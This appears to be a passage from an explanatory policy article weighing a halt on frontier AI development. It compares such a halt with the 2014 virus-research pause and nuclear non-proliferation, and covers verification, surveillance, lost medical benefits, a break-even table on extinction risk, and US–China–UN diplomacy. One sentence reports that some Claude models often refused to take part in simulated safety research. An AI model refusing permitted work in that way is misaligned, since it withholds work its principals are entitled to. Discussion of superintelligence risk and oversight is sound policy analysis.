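These pauses show that a leading company can stop for a week or two without collapsing, since OpenAI had a stronger model, GPT-6.2 Astra, available by November. The pauses provide much less evidence about a halt of several years, during which investors might leave and researchers might move to a competitor. OpenAI also chose what to stop and when to resume, so neither pause tested whether rivals could verify one another's restraint.

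### The pause on risky virus research

In October 2014, the US government stopped new funding for experiments that could be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more easily spread through the air among mammals. Two teams had already altered bird flu so that it could spread between ferrets. That summer, accidents at federal laboratories may have exposed dozens of workers to anthrax.

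The pause had force because most of the affected scientists depended on federal grants, and it halted 21 projects. But the National Institutes of Health (NIH) later allowed ten of those projects to continue, and the government could ask, but not require, researchers with other funding to stop. The pause did not bind foreign governments.

The definition of what the pause covered also caused trouble. In 2016, NIH decided that it did not cover work on bat coronaviruses by the nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance and the Wuhan Institute of Virology. EcoHealth had to stop and report if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In 2021, NIH said EcoHealth had failed to promptly report a result in which infected mice became sicker. EcoHealth disputed this. A limit on a capability depends on researchers reporting results that may end their own experiment.

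During the pause, officials commissioned Gryphon Scientific to study the risks, and its study was disputed. In December 2017, after three years, the government resumed funding under a new review process, but there was still no agreement about the danger. In May 2025, President Trump ordered another pause.

AI companies pay for most of their own research, so the US government can't stop it by withholding grants. The government would need a law, or control over something the companies need, such as chips.

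### What held back nuclear weapons

In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. Nearly every country belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea joined but later left and tested a bomb.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered countries access to nuclear power in return for giving up nuclear weapons. Many of these countries also had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals, but neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues propose that members of an AI agreement keep access to existing models and to chips, which would similarly make a limit on AI easier to accept.

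Nuclear weapons were also easier to control because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes large, specialised plants. Even so, Iraq hid much of its nuclear weapons programme from inspectors until after the 1991 Gulf War, and governments then gave the inspectors wider powers. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands and later sold the technology to other countries.

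If AI chips are like uranium, model weights are more like Khan's designs, but more useful to a thief. A thief needs only a few chips to use a model's weights, but would need years of work and a supply of uranium to build a bomb from a design.

The United States and the Soviet Union also accepted very intrusive inspections despite distrusting each other. From 1988, American inspectors lived next to a Soviet missile factory and Soviet inspectors lived next to one in Utah. Barnett cites the later START treaties as evidence that rivals can accept such checks. By contrast, the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons included no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing it.

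Training runs are harder to count than missiles, and the nuclear treaty that Scher and colleagues take as a model has remained in force despite four failures. They say that nobody can be allowed to build superintelligence even once, and the treaty would have failed by that standard.

### If rivals won't stop

The most common objection to a halt is that other countries would carry on. Scher and colleagues largely agree, estimating that the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and that the next contender might need a couple of years if both countries stopped. Recent measurements suggest the six-month estimate is now too long, since the best Chinese open-weight model was 93 days behind in early December.

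Catching up is easier than leading, though. Chinese developers can distil American models and copy methods that have already worked. Their progress might therefore slow if American companies stopped giving them anything new to copy, but nobody knows by how much. Moonshot's work on K3.1 Pro suggests that the leading Chinese companies can also make progress of their own.

Casar said some people, including some in the tech industry, opposed a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. His bill would start the pause anyway and require the new department to pursue such agreements. Congress could instead make a long pause depend on China accepting a similar one that both countries could verify. This would protect the American lead, but it would let either country block the pause by refusing to negotiate.

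### Surveillance and lost benefits

A government that tracks chips, inspects data centres and interviews researchers could use the same powers against its critics. Scher and colleagues accept this risk but think the present course is worse, because it might give unmatched power to whoever controlled a superintelligence, a group they imagine as one to ten people. They would limit abuse of the monitoring powers by sharing control between countries, keeping the powers narrow and making their use public.

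The strength of this argument depends on whether superintelligence is close. If it is, inspections of large data centres seem a modest burden. If it is decades away or impossible, governments would have gained these powers for no benefit. The extent of the monitoring also matters, because watching home computers would affect ordinary people in a way that watching a few hundred data centres need not.

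The benefits lost to a halt could be very large. If better models would have prevented 1 percent of the world's 10 million yearly cancer deaths, a ten-year delay would result in a million more deaths. If they would have prevented 5 percent of the world's 60 million yearly deaths from all causes, the same delay would result in 30 million more. People could still use existing models for medical research during a halt, so these figures include only the additional deaths that stronger models would have prevented.

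The break-even rule gives the chance of extinction at which a halt would prevent as many deaths as it caused, counting only the eight billion people now alive.

| Lives lost to a ten-year delay | If the halt removed all the risk | If it removed a tenth of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.0125% | 0.125% |
| 30 million | 0.375% | 3.75% |

Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent would favour the halt in every case, while someone who puts it at one in 10,000 would always reject it. Experts disagree by at least that much. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 percent of the AI researchers who answered gave at least a 10 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI surpassed people at every task. The worry is therefore common among researchers, but their answers are opinions about something that has never happened and don't prove that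 the worry is right.

A halt saves lives only if people use the time well. Some companies hope that AI models will soon do most alignment research. In that case, a short pause might be enough, or a long one might deprive researchers of the best means of doing this work. Scher and colleagues reply that models too weak to be dangerous may also be too weak to solve alignment, while stronger ones may not be trustworthy enough. AISI's simulations of safety research, in which some Claude models often refused to take part, slightly support the second point.

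### Washington, Beijing and the United Nations

President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Roll Call reports that he also called AI a race that America was winning and would keep winning. His administration has been willing to stop particular models, as it did in June, but has relied on voluntary commitments for the industry as a whole.

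China says it supports international rules. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, but it was meant to coordinate policy and widen access, not to cap training. China would have reason to distrust a cap that froze progress while American companies were ahead and owned far more chips. China and the United States have agreed on one narrow limit. In November 2024, President Xi Jinping and President Biden said that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

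Xi was in Washington for a state visit the week Sanders and Casar introduced their bill. Sanders urged Trump to discuss a ban on superintelligence with Xi. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked for a more modest agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards".

The UN can bring governments together but can't make the United States or China stop development. In 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular meeting of governments to discuss it, but neither can issue binding rules. On 23 November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI's risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The Security Council can impose binding measures, but the United States and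 China can each veto them.
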